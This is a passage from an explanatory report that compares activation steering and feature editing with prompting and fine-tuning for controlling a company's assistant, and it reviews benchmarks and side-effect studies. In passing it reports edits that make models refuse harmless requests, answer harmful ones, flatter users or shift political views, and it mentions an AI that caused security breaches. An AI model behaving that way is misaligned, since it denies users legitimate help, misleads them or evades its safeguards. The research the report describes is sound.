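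A company that uses open weights also doesn't have to give up its model when a vendor retires it. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and it is shutting down the original GPT-5 in December 2026, 16 months after that version's date. A bank that has downloaded a model can keep it, along with any fine-tuning or edits, for as long as it likes. It will still want to switch eventually, because newer models are better and cheaper.

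### Why can't customers edit a closed model?

A customer of a closed model sends text to the vendor's computers and receives text back. The model's activations exist only on those computers while it produces the answer, so the customer can't record them to find a direction or add a vector to them. The customer also can't change the weights directly. Prompting works because it needs only text. Fine-tuning can work because the vendor can train the model on the customer's examples without revealing the weights.

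A vendor could offer steering in the same way, letting customers choose features and strengths from a menu. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was a public version of a closed model with one such setting, so the barrier is commercial rather than technical. But the vendor would have to maintain an SAE for each model, and customers could accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Fine-tuning carries a similar risk, which vendors have accepted in the past.

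Goodfire tried to sell editing as a service for open-weight models. Its hosted interface, Ember, opened in December 2024 with Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire deprecated Ember in February 2026, so a bank that had built its assistant on it would have faced the same problem as OpenAI's fine-tuning customers.

Goodfire's later work includes research on guiding a model's training and a system for collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The reported price suggests that AI developers value knowledge of a model's internals, but it isn't evidence of demand from companies that want a formal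 assistant.

Guide Labs, another startup, builds language models meant to be interpretable by design, so users don't have to search a finished model for its concepts. A company that chooses such a model for its controls also has to accept the model's general ability, which matters more to most customers than the controls do.

For now, a bank that wants to edit a model's features will normally have to download the model, obtain or train an SAE (or compute its own vectors), and run the edited model on a server it controls.

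### What do companies use?

The best evidence on what companies do comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). They studied AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or being piloted. They also received 306 survey responses and based their main results on the 86 that described such agents.

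In the study's interviews, 14 of 20 teams used off-the-shelf models with prompts and no changes to the weights, a figure the abstract gives as 70% of agents. Of the other six teams, five used fine-tuning on examples, three of them only for selected clients, and the sixth used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Seventeen of the 20 teams relied on closed models, so few teams could have edited the model they used. The other three used open-weight models for reasons such as high volume or rules against sharing sensitive data.

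The sample is small and not random. Pan and colleagues began with teams at large technology companies in their professional network and found others from there. They also advertised the survey at events linked to the University of California, Berkeley, in an online course and on social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, so a bank in Asia with strict data rules might find that its competitors' practices differ from those in the survey.

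Some of the teams said fine-tuning took a lot of work and had to be repeated, at considerable cost, whenever they changed models. Two said existing models already met their needs. Goodfire's customers similarly told it in 2024 that they preferred to adjust prompts and move quickly to newer models. Goodfire presented this as an opportunity for feature steering, but a feature edit is also tied to one model, so the objection about changing models applies to both methods.

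Prompts can also break after a model upgrade. Some teams ran old models alongside new ones because their prompts and tests depended on how a particular model behaved. The bank should therefore budget for testing its prompt on each new model, a cost the table includes.

### Reading features without changing them

A company can also use internal features without editing them. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company and one of Ember's first users, uses them to detect personal data. Such a detector runs text through a model, records which features become active, and passes their values to a small classifier that predicts whether the text contains personal data, such as a name or an address.

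Goodfire demonstrated the method on financial news. It used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", to judge whether a text was positive or negative. A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the feature values, was right 75% of the time. That is too low for catching personal data, but Goodfire had spent little time on tuning. Goodfire suggested that such classifiers might be faster and cheaper than prompting or fine-tuning a model for the same job.

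Detection avoids the main risk of editing because it doesn't change the assistant's answers until someone acts on the result. It is also easier to use with closed models. The bank could run a small open-weight model on its own server to check messages for account numbers, remove them, and send the rest to whichever assistant it prefers.

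## Does editing produce the requested behaviour as well as prompting and fine-tuning do?

In most published comparisons, editing doesn't work better than prompting, which it would have to do to be worth its higher cost to the bank. Turning up a single SAE feature works much less well than writing a prompt. Edits learned through training can produce more of the requested behaviour than a prompt does, but they damage the rest of the answer more.

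### AxBench

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025 along with their ReFT-r1 method, compares steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same task. Each method had to make a model work a concept into its answers to ordinary requests, much as the Golden Gate Bridge model did. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. For fine-tuning, the model learned from 72 example answers that contained the concept.

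A judge, itself a language model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for relating to the request (i) and for fluency (f). AxBench combines the three by their harmonic mean:

total = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores zero on any one count gets a harmonic mean of zero, because the reciprocal of a score grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, turned up a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and the model recommended sights in Beijing. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance to the request. The ordinary average is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. A company would probably prefer the harmonic mean, because sights in Beijing don't help a customer who asked about Alabama.

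SAE features had an average total of 0.165 across both models, compared with 0.894 for prompting. Any answer without a zero gets a total of at least 1, so at least 83% of the SAE answers scored zero on at least one of the three counts. The table gives the average total for each model.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
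| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it edits the model's activations rather than its weights. So on the smaller model, a trained edit did as well as a prompt. On the larger model, prompting did half again as well as it had on the smaller one, while the other methods hardly improved. Both models date from 2024 and are small by commercial standards. If prompting keeps improving with size, the gap between it and the other methods is wider for the models most companies use.

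Raising the steering strength does not close the gap. With every steering method, answers became less relevant to the request as the strength rose. In the earlier of the two layers tested, even the concept score eventually fell.

Detecting a concept in a text was also much easier than getting the model to produce it. Difference-of-means vectors were among the best at detection, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but they were bad at steering the model's output.

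### Choosing better features

The SAEs should have had an advantage in AxBench, because every concept was the label of one of their features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may partly explain the poor results, since Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract meanings. However, selecting the feature that best detected the concept in example texts scored slightly worse than selecting it by label.

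*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation. Some features mainly respond to the model's input, while others mainly influence its output. One feature responded strongly to the word "primary", but when the researchers turned it up far enough, the model just repeated "school", as if completing "primary school". The paper proposes an "output score" that estimates a feature's direct influence on the next token, using one run of the model and no examples of the concept. Features with high output scores steered better and gave more fluent text.

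Later tests are less encouraging about the output score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, and got better results in all three of its models. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it does when turned up. On the AxBench concepts in the smaller Gemma model, this raised the average score by 23% over no selection, while the paper's figures imply that selecting by output score lowered it by about 6%.

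A 23% improvement is also small in absolute terms, because the score without selection was 0.140. A filter like this raises the average by discarding features that look unpromising, along with the concepts they represent. The bank needs formality and can't replace it with a trait that has a better feature.

#### The partial rebuttal

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a certain tag. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between feature and tag. Finally, they tested each feature at 20 strengths on 20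 requests and chose the best strength for each.

When steered with features from several of the forums, the 9-billion-parameter model scored about as well as it had with LoRA in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its score also rose, perhaps because the tags were simpler than the old labels. Feature steering nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, but its overall score was lower because its answers were worse in other respects.

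The improvement probably comes more from better labels than from the choice of strength. Jørgensen and Hansen say they differ from AxBench in choosing a separate strength for each feature, but Wu and colleagues write that they also chose the strength for each concept in AxBench.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not rerun LoRA on the new tags. Since prompting did better on the tags, LoRA might have too. Their 50 best matches are also the topics the SAE captured most clearly, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from the whole list. They also failed to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model well with the method.

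The paper concludes that feature steering is "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production. It describes steering as more promising for research, where turning up a feature is a good test of whether its label is right. In one of the milder examples of this damage, a model with an "alcohol" feature turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French, then warned the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 1.5 out of 2.

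#### Is prompting an unfair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting may be an unfair standard, because developers train these models to follow instructions but not to respond to steering vectors. This objection is fair if the question is how well researchers understand a model's internals. Steering can do worse than a method that draws on a huge amount of earlier training, and that proves little about their understanding.

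Whether the comparison is fair doesn't matter to a company choosing a method, because the developer has already paid for that training and the bank benefits from it either way. *On representation steering*, by the first author of AxBench, gives the same reason for prompting's success and still advises researchers to always start with a prompting baseline. It adds that by July 2025 newer steering methods had narrowed the gap with prompting but not closed it.

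### SteerScope

By October 2026, some trained edits had overtaken prompting on AxBench's combined score. Yang and colleagues asked whether this was still true when more side effects were counted. Their test suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Of its 15 measures, one covers the requested concept and 11 cover side effects, including loss of knowledge, mathematical ability and refusals. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and with less or different training data.

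The next table gives results for 50 of the concepts. Concept gain is how much the concept score rises compared with the unedited model, and instruction loss is how much the score for how well answers relate to the request falls. Both scores run from 0 to 2. A-PSR is the version of PSR that imitates a prompt at every layer of the model.

| Method | Concept gain, 2 billion | Instruction loss, 2 billion | Concept gain, 9 billion | Instruction loss, 9 billion |
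|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 1.08 | 0.04 |
| Fixed blunt prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.45 | 0.51 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A-PSR produced more of the concept than both the tailored prompt and LoRA on both models, and on the larger model its instruction loss was almost the same as LoRA's. So an edit can compete with fine-tuning, at least when the fine-tuning uses only 72 examples. The SAE feature and the difference of means cannot compete with fine-tuning. On the larger model, they had a fraction of A-PSR's effect and made answers less relevant than A-PSR did.

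Prompting kept one advantage on both models, because no activation edit, at any strength that Yang and colleagues tried, had a larger effect than the tailored prompt without more side effects overall. At its best setting, A-PSR worsened the 11 side-effect measures by an average of 11 percentage points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one.

That average gives each side effect equal weight, but a bank may care much more about some than others. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat the prompt on effect and side effects combined. The figure fell to 89% and 92% for the two models when the weights favoured just a few measures, so a company that cares about only one or two side effects might find an edit that suits it better.

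The blunt prompt told the model to include the concept even if it was irrelevant or made no sense. On the larger model, this prompt had a bigger effect than any of the edits, but it also caused one of the larger drops in instruction following. A prompt's wording can therefore increase the effect while reducing relevance, much as stronger steering does.

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same questions on which they scored it, which inflates the scores of methods with an adjustable strength. But they made all single-layer edits at layer 20. In AxBench, both ReFT-r1 and the difference of means worked considerably better at layer 10 of the smaller model than at layer 20, so SteerScope may underrate them on that model.

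#### Fewer examples and other languages

Much of the trained edits' success depends on having enough data. When Yang and colleagues cut the training set from 144 examples per concept to 24, the tailored prompt performed best on both models. On the larger one, it raised the combined score by 1.06, compared with 0.91 for A-PSR and only 0.09 for LoRA. A-PSR's improvement also depended on which examples were used, typically varying by about 0.12 between random sets of 24 on the smaller model. The prompt used no training examples, so it had no such variation.

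Differences of means kept more of their effect when data was scarce, but their effect was small even with more data. With 24 examples, they raised the smaller model's combined score by 0.03. HyperSteer, the network that turns a written request into a vector, also kept much of its effect when data was scarce.

A bank with customers in several languages would want an edit built from English examples to work in all of them. Yang and colleagues tested this in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, prompting kept all of its improvement in the combined score, LoRA and A-PSR kept 92%, and differences of means kept 46%. On the larger model, prompting, LoRA and A-PSR each kept about 95%.

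The concept usually carried over to other languages, but the answers got worse in other ways. With a difference of means on the smaller model, the concept gain was 0.31 both in English and in the other languages, while the instruction loss rose from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the others. A team that checked only whether the Korean answers were formal would miss this problem.

### Traits closer to a company's

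Neither benchmark tests anything like the bank's profile. Both take their concepts from SAE labels and reward a method for forcing those concepts into answers where they don't belong. Formality doesn't compete with the content of an answer the way a mention of a bridge does, so steering for formality may reduce instruction-following less than SteerScope's results suggest.

In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested requirements closer to those a company would have. These covered personality, sentiment and language style, each at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest requirement might be to express autonomy, the next to do so in a particular way, such as by stressing that people make their own choices, and the narrowest to use an exact word, such as "self-authored". They compared prompts with several kinds of steering vector, but not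 SAE features, on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

On broad personality traits, a difference of means slightly outscored a prompt without examples on all three models. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it scored 3.10 out of 4, against 2.99 for the prompt. A prompt with three pairs of example answers tied with the difference of means on Gemma and beat it on the other two models. In Bas and Novak's results, steering also slightly outscored prompting for personality traits. These results are the best evidence that a simple edit could handle the bank's requirement for a formal tone.

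The vectors did much worse as the requirements became more exact. In the Gemma model, the difference of means scored an average of 2.76 over the three subjects on broad requirements, but only 0.07 on exact wording. RePS, a trained steering vector, fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed at about 3.0. If the bank wants every answer about overdrafts to include a particular phrase, it should ask for the phrase in the prompt.

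These studies mostly measure whether a method can make a model add something, but the bank's rule on investment advice requires the model to withhold something. *On representation steering* reports that this kind of restriction held against attempts to talk the model out of it when it was imposed with RePS, but not when it was imposed with a prompt. That may be a reason to prefer an edit for the bank's rule.

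#### Can the judges be trusted?

Language models gave all the scores for concept, relevance and fluency in these studies. SteerScope checked several other side effects, such as loss of knowledge and mathematical ability, against known answers. Wu and colleagues compared their judge model with five people who each rated 30 answers. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the people's scores, which had a correlation of 0.57 with one another. The judge was therefore about as reliable as one more person, on a task where people agree only moderately.

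Jørgensen and Hansen found clear mistakes in the judge's scoring. In one case, with a "Spain" feature turned up, the model wrote a code example with a comment in Spanish, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to score more generously than the judge on some measures, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

A bigger problem for the bank is that the AxBench and SteerScope judges were told to base the instruction score only on whether an answer was on the right topic. An answer about overdrafts that stated the wrong fee could get full marks. The software also cut answers off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the scores don't reflect problems that appear later in a long answer.

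### Does editing give finer control?

Goodfire's case for finer control has two parts: that prompts control degree poorly, and that edits do it well.

In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model instructions such as "formality: 2/7", varying the number from 1 to 7, and had another model rate the results on the same scale. Each step up should ideally have raised the rating by one point, but the average rise was 0.32, so going from the lowest setting to the highest moved the rating by about two points instead of six.

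Zhang and colleagues' own method did better, at 0.61 per step, without changing the activations. It compares the probability of each possible next token with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone", then exaggerates or shrinks the difference. In a trial, 12 people used sliders based on this method to match sample texts. They met 3.61 of 4 requirements on average, compared with 3.31 with ordinary prompts. Finer control is therefore possible without editing features, but this method needs the model's full list of token probabilities, which is why the researchers used an open-weight model.

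*DIAL* (2026) turns the same idea into an edit. For a chosen level α, it defines a target probability for each token:

target ∝ (probability without the instruction)^(1−α) × (probability with it)^α

At α = 1, the target is the prompted model's output. Suppose the instruction raises a token's probability from 10% to 20%. At α = 0.5 the formula gives 14%, and at α = 2 it gives 40%, before the software rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. Computing the target directly requires running the model twice for every token. DIAL avoids the second run by training a small network to edit the activations so that the output approximates the target for any α from 0.5 to 2.

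As the level rose over that range, the average concept score in the larger Gemma model climbed steadily from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. Scores with FLAS, an earlier trained network whose architecture *Persona Dosing* builds on, covered about half that range. Giving the model the same instruction with a number for how closely to follow it did not produce fine control. The result also held for personality traits. For seven traits left out of its training, DIAL raised Gemma's average score from 12 out of 100 without an instruction to 76 at level 1 and 91 at level 2. An ordinary prompt scored 92.5.

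So small models respond poorly to a number in a prompt, and a suitably trained edit adjusts their output more smoothly. But the prompts in both studies contained little more than a number. A prompt that described each level of formality, or gave an example of each, might work better, and so might a larger model.

The result also doesn't extend to every edit with an adjustable strength. DIAL is trained on intermediate levels, whereas SAE features and differences of means are not. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) steered a model towards gratitude and towards a sense of lacking control. Both effects grew with steering strength, but at the lowest strength the effect was weaker than a prompt's for gratitude and stronger than a prompt's for lack of control. At the highest strength, only 72% and 77% of the answers were in a usable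 form.

Some of the bank's requirements should apply fully or not at all. In one example, *DIAL* applies the instruction "Do not give investment advice" at several strengths when a customer asks whether to buy a stock. When the instruction is weakened, the reply begins "Possibly". DIAL was also poor at following rules that a program can check, such as answering in a given format. On a standard set of such rules, DIAL alone reached at most 54% in the Gemma model, compared with 73% for prompting.

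The most useful result in *DIAL* is that prompting and editing worked better together than either did alone. On the AxBench concepts, a prompt alone scored 1.05, DIAL alone 1.06, and the two combined 1.20. Adding DIAL to a prompt also improved rule-following in five of six models at level 1. This supports the arrangement Goodfire expected, in which a prompt states the rules and an edit adjusts matters of degree.

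## What else changes when one behaviour is edited?

A style edit can make a model much less accurate. Sprejer and colleagues showed this with Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a written description into a list of features and values. They gave the tool 14 descriptions, such as "concise and direct" and "motivational and inspiring", and applied the resulting edits to two Llama models. They tested the edited models on 171 MMLU questions, three from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects, and had them reason in writing before choosing an answer.

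Each model also answered the questions with no style request, with the request in the prompt, and with both the request and the edit. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 1 to 5 for style and for coherence.

| Model | Method | Style | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8 billion | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8 billion | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
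| 8 billion | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70 billion | No request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70 billion | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70 billion | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70 billion | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer produced a little more of the requested style than the prompt did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 points and the larger one's by 13. A coherence score of 2 means a reader can pick out some relevant ideas but may not see the answer's purpose. The least coherent answers were right 30% to 35% of the time, and the most coherent ones 70% to 90%. Some of the accuracy loss came from answers that were counted as wrong because they never stated a choice in the required format.

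The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the style. When Auto Steer made the smaller model "educational and accessible", the model got 24.7% of the questions right, about what guessing would achieve with four options. It got 32.2% right with humour and 33.3% with emotion. The larger model did worst with the motivational style, at 36.3%.

Concise answers, which the bank wants, were among the least affected, with 60.8% correct on the smaller model. The test is not very informative about formality, because the models already scored 4.9 out of 5 for professional style without being asked for it. As with fine-tuning for warmth, the risk is greater for a company that wants an emotional tone than for the bank.

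The prompt's lack of side effects is weak evidence in its favour, because it raised the average style score by only 0.2 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one. Sprejer and colleagues also note, as limits of their test, that they used one tool, one exam, one family of models and an AI judge, and ran Auto Steer only at its default strength. The last limit matters most, since a weaker edit might have kept more of the accuracy.

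### Why an edit spreads

If a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, the directions that represent them have to overlap. Suppose the directions for formality and for detailed explanation each have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Pushing an activation 2.5 units towards formality also moves it 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 units towards detailed explanation, which the edit wasn't meant to change.

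Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into a measurement. If h is the activation before the edit, x the activation afterwards, and f the direction of some other feature, the collateral damage is the average over all such features of:

(f · (x − h))²

Squaring makes one large disturbance count for more than several small ones. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy fell as this number rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 across six benchmarks. The formula describes the damage at the edited layer. Later layers process the altered activation, so overlap alone may not predict how the model's answer will change.

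### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours that matter in real products, such as giving examples and admitting uncertainty. They studied how steering each one affected all the others in the models' finished answers. They tested two Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, and a Qwen model with 7 billion.

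The result for each model is a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they measured. They filled it in as follows:

1. They computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and checked that it changed that behaviour in the intended direction. This worked for 52, 52 and 47 of the 67 behaviours in the three models.
2. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths at which the text stayed free of garbled or repetitive wording.
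3. The steered model answered 96 prompts, four times each at five strengths within that range. The prompts included coding problems, angry complaints and requests close to the limits of what a model should answer.
4. A larger Gemma model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and each behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength rose, and averaged the slopes over the prompts.

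The side effect is w × M, where w is the width of the range of strengths and M is the average slope. If the strength runs from −2 to 2 and the score for giving examples rises by 0.2 per unit, the side effect is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so each steered behaviour had about 22 to 33 side effects. Significant effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. In a small control test, vectors pointing in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general.

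Some of the strongest effects would matter to a bank. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points. An assistant steered to explain overdraft rules clearly might also start suggesting what the customer should do next, which is close to advice. Steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92 points, so an assistant steered to be brief might leave out the worked example a customer needs to understand a fee.

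#### More or less elaboration

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It ranged from terse replies to replies in which the model took more initiative, explained in more depth and guided the user step by step. Many edits with unrelated names pushed the model toward one end or the other.

Steering itself seems to make these behaviours change together. Answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects, and the choice of behaviours alone does not account for the pattern, because the strongest pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of the variation. A company could shorten its testing by first checking whether an edit makes answers more or less elaborate, but that check would miss many side effects. Roughly half of the significant effects stayed about the same after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern from the data.

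#### Effects that run in opposite directions

Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The two effects come from different interventions, so they need not match. For example, a thorough answer about a mortgage covers many points, including what the bank cannot know yet, but an assistant pushed to express doubt may only say that it depends.

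The usual way to predict side effects is to compute the cosine of the angle between two steering vectors. This fails when two behaviours affect each other with opposite signs, as thoroughness and uncertainty do. The angle is the same whichever behaviour is edited, so the method predicts the same effect in both directions and gets one of them wrong. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in the side effects of behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best variant explained 23%.

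#### A forecast without steering

Ong and colleagues devised a better forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only 1,300 to 2,000 answers from the unedited model, while measuring the full matrix took about 128,000 answers generated with steering.

From the ordinary answers, they learned a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the layer where the steering happens. They also trained a probe r for each behaviour, a set of weights that estimates from the later activations how strongly an answer shows that behaviour. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is:

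(Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

If the steering vector vᵢ for behaviour i becomes (0.3, −0.5) at the later layer and the probe for behaviour j is (0.4, 0.6), the forecast is their dot product, 0.12 − 0.30 = −0.18, so steering i should suppress j. The forecast for the effect of steering j on i uses a different vector and probe, so it can have the opposite sign.

The method predicted the right direction for 68% to 78% of the side effects it rated in the strongest tenth. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50% to 58%. The method was worse at predicting the size of side effects, which depends mainly on the behaviour affected. Some behaviours shift easily whatever the edit. A list of these behaviours identified the largest side effects more accurately than the method did, but compiling it requires steering data.

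The forecast gets about a quarter of the directions wrong, so it cannot replace testing, but the bank can use it to decide what to test first. Any errors in the AI judge's scores also affect the forecast. A second AI judge from another model family gave scores close to the first's. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, only four met the threshold the researchers had set for agreement.

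### Warnings from 2024

Anthropic had found similar problems two years earlier in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), which describes a test of 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model from the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Each feature's steering factor could range from −20 to 20. The model kept most of its accuracy on tests of general and medical knowledge when the factor was between −5 and 5, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range.

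Steering caused unwanted changes in behaviour even inside the sweet spot. Turning a feature for discussions of gender bias up from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature do not reliably predict what steering with it will do.

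The study also found that turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered bias scores in all nine categories, including a 17% fall for age, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. In a later paper, *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues computed and tuned a separate vector for each of eight kinds of bias. The vectors beat prompting and improved results by an average of 12.8% on the test used for tuning. On two other tests, the improvements were 8.3% and 1%, so a company should measure an edit on questions it did not use for tuning.

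Prompts had side effects too. In a small experiment on political questions, Anthropic found that they were about as targeted as feature steering.

#### A refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse dangerous requests more often. They found a suitable feature by looking at which features were active during a single refusal, then clamped its activation at 10 or 12 for every prompt. They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety first.

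| Measure | Unedited | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused (WildGuard) | 58% | 70% | 91% | 96% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 22% | 55% | 36% | 46% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69% | 68% | 59% | 36% |
| School mathematics | 83% | 84% | 70% | 36% |

Clamping the feature did what O'Brien and colleagues wanted, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests and get much worse at mathematics. The prompt left accuracy almost unchanged but caused more false refusals than clamping did on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

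The model scored lower because it answered more exam questions wrongly, and the researchers found no cases where it refused to answer them. Safety was not the cause, since accuracy could fall even further when they strengthened a feature for Western philosophy instead, and the model then named the computer scientist Alan Turing as the creator of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Editing a refusal feature in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also lowered its mathematics score from 79% to 61%.

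This risk applies directly to the last row of the bank's profile, which strengthens a feature for politely declining. If that edit applied to every message, the assistant would probably refuse ordinary questions about overdrafts and make arithmetic mistakes.

### Effects on safety and social behaviour

Exam-style questions miss some of the most important side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models to change how often the models refused, made things up or showed social bias. They also measured other behaviours the edits were not supposed to affect, using 18 datasets in all. Reasoning hardly changed. The largest changes were in how the models treated users, such as whether they flattered them or favoured particular brands.

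The direction of a side effect could also depend on the model. Edits meant to reduce made-up statements shifted one model's political opinions to the left and another's to the right. A bank that tested its edit only on banking questions would not notice a political shift or a new tendency to agree with customers.

Editing an ordinary trait can also change what a model refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, studied six models and found that some edits made a model more willing to answer harmful requests, while others made it refuse harmless ones. It was hard to predict from the trait's name which would happen.

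Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap with the direction that controls refusal. In all but the smallest model, the more closely a vector matched that direction, the more it strengthened refusals. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship in their own data, and warn that an edit is not necessarily safe just because it has little similarity to the refusal direction. The results may differ because Li and colleagues focused on harmful requests, including some worded to get past a model's safeguards, while Ong and colleagues pooled six kinds of prompts that were mostly ordinary. A company should therefore test refusals directly, even if its edit concerns only tone.

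### Do gentler edits do less harm?

Much of this damage may come from crude edits, and there is good evidence for that in the case of accuracy. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions too much. Without this filter, the side effects often more than doubled. The filter may also explain why edits preserved reasoning in their tests but not under Auto Steer's default settings.

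Lowering the strength of an edit does less to prevent changes in other behaviours than to keep the text fluent. Ong and colleagues found side effects at strengths where the text was still fluent, and most grew roughly linearly with strength. Halving the strength would then roughly halve the side effects, but it would also halve the change the company wanted.

#### Editing only when necessary

A conditional edit applies only when certain conditions are met, so it doesn't affect most conversations. O'Brien and colleagues suggested using their refusal feature this way, since safe prompts don't need it. When Siu and colleagues used conditions instead of their filter, the edits usually caused fewer side effects than edits with neither, and worked about as well or better.

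The exception was bias, where the condition failed to separate relevant questions from everyday requests, so the edit affected both. The bank's rule on investment advice could fail in the same way. Conditions also don't help with formality, because the bank wants it in every answer.

#### Removing the harmful part of a vector

Another approach is to find out how an edit does its damage and correct it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, did this for steering inside the attention components. There, each token has a query, which the model compares with a key for every token so far to decide where to look for information. If steering adds a vector r to the query at strength α, the score of a token with key k changes by:

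α(r · k) / √d

The number d is the length of the vectors. Because the keys differ, steering changes the scores by different amounts and moves attention from some tokens to others. If every score rose by the same amount, attention would not change, because the model converts the scores into shares of a fixed total. Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 tokens in a text of about 250 received 80% of the attention, and that steering often drew attention away from them. In the bank's case, the model might give less attention to the fee in a retrieved document.

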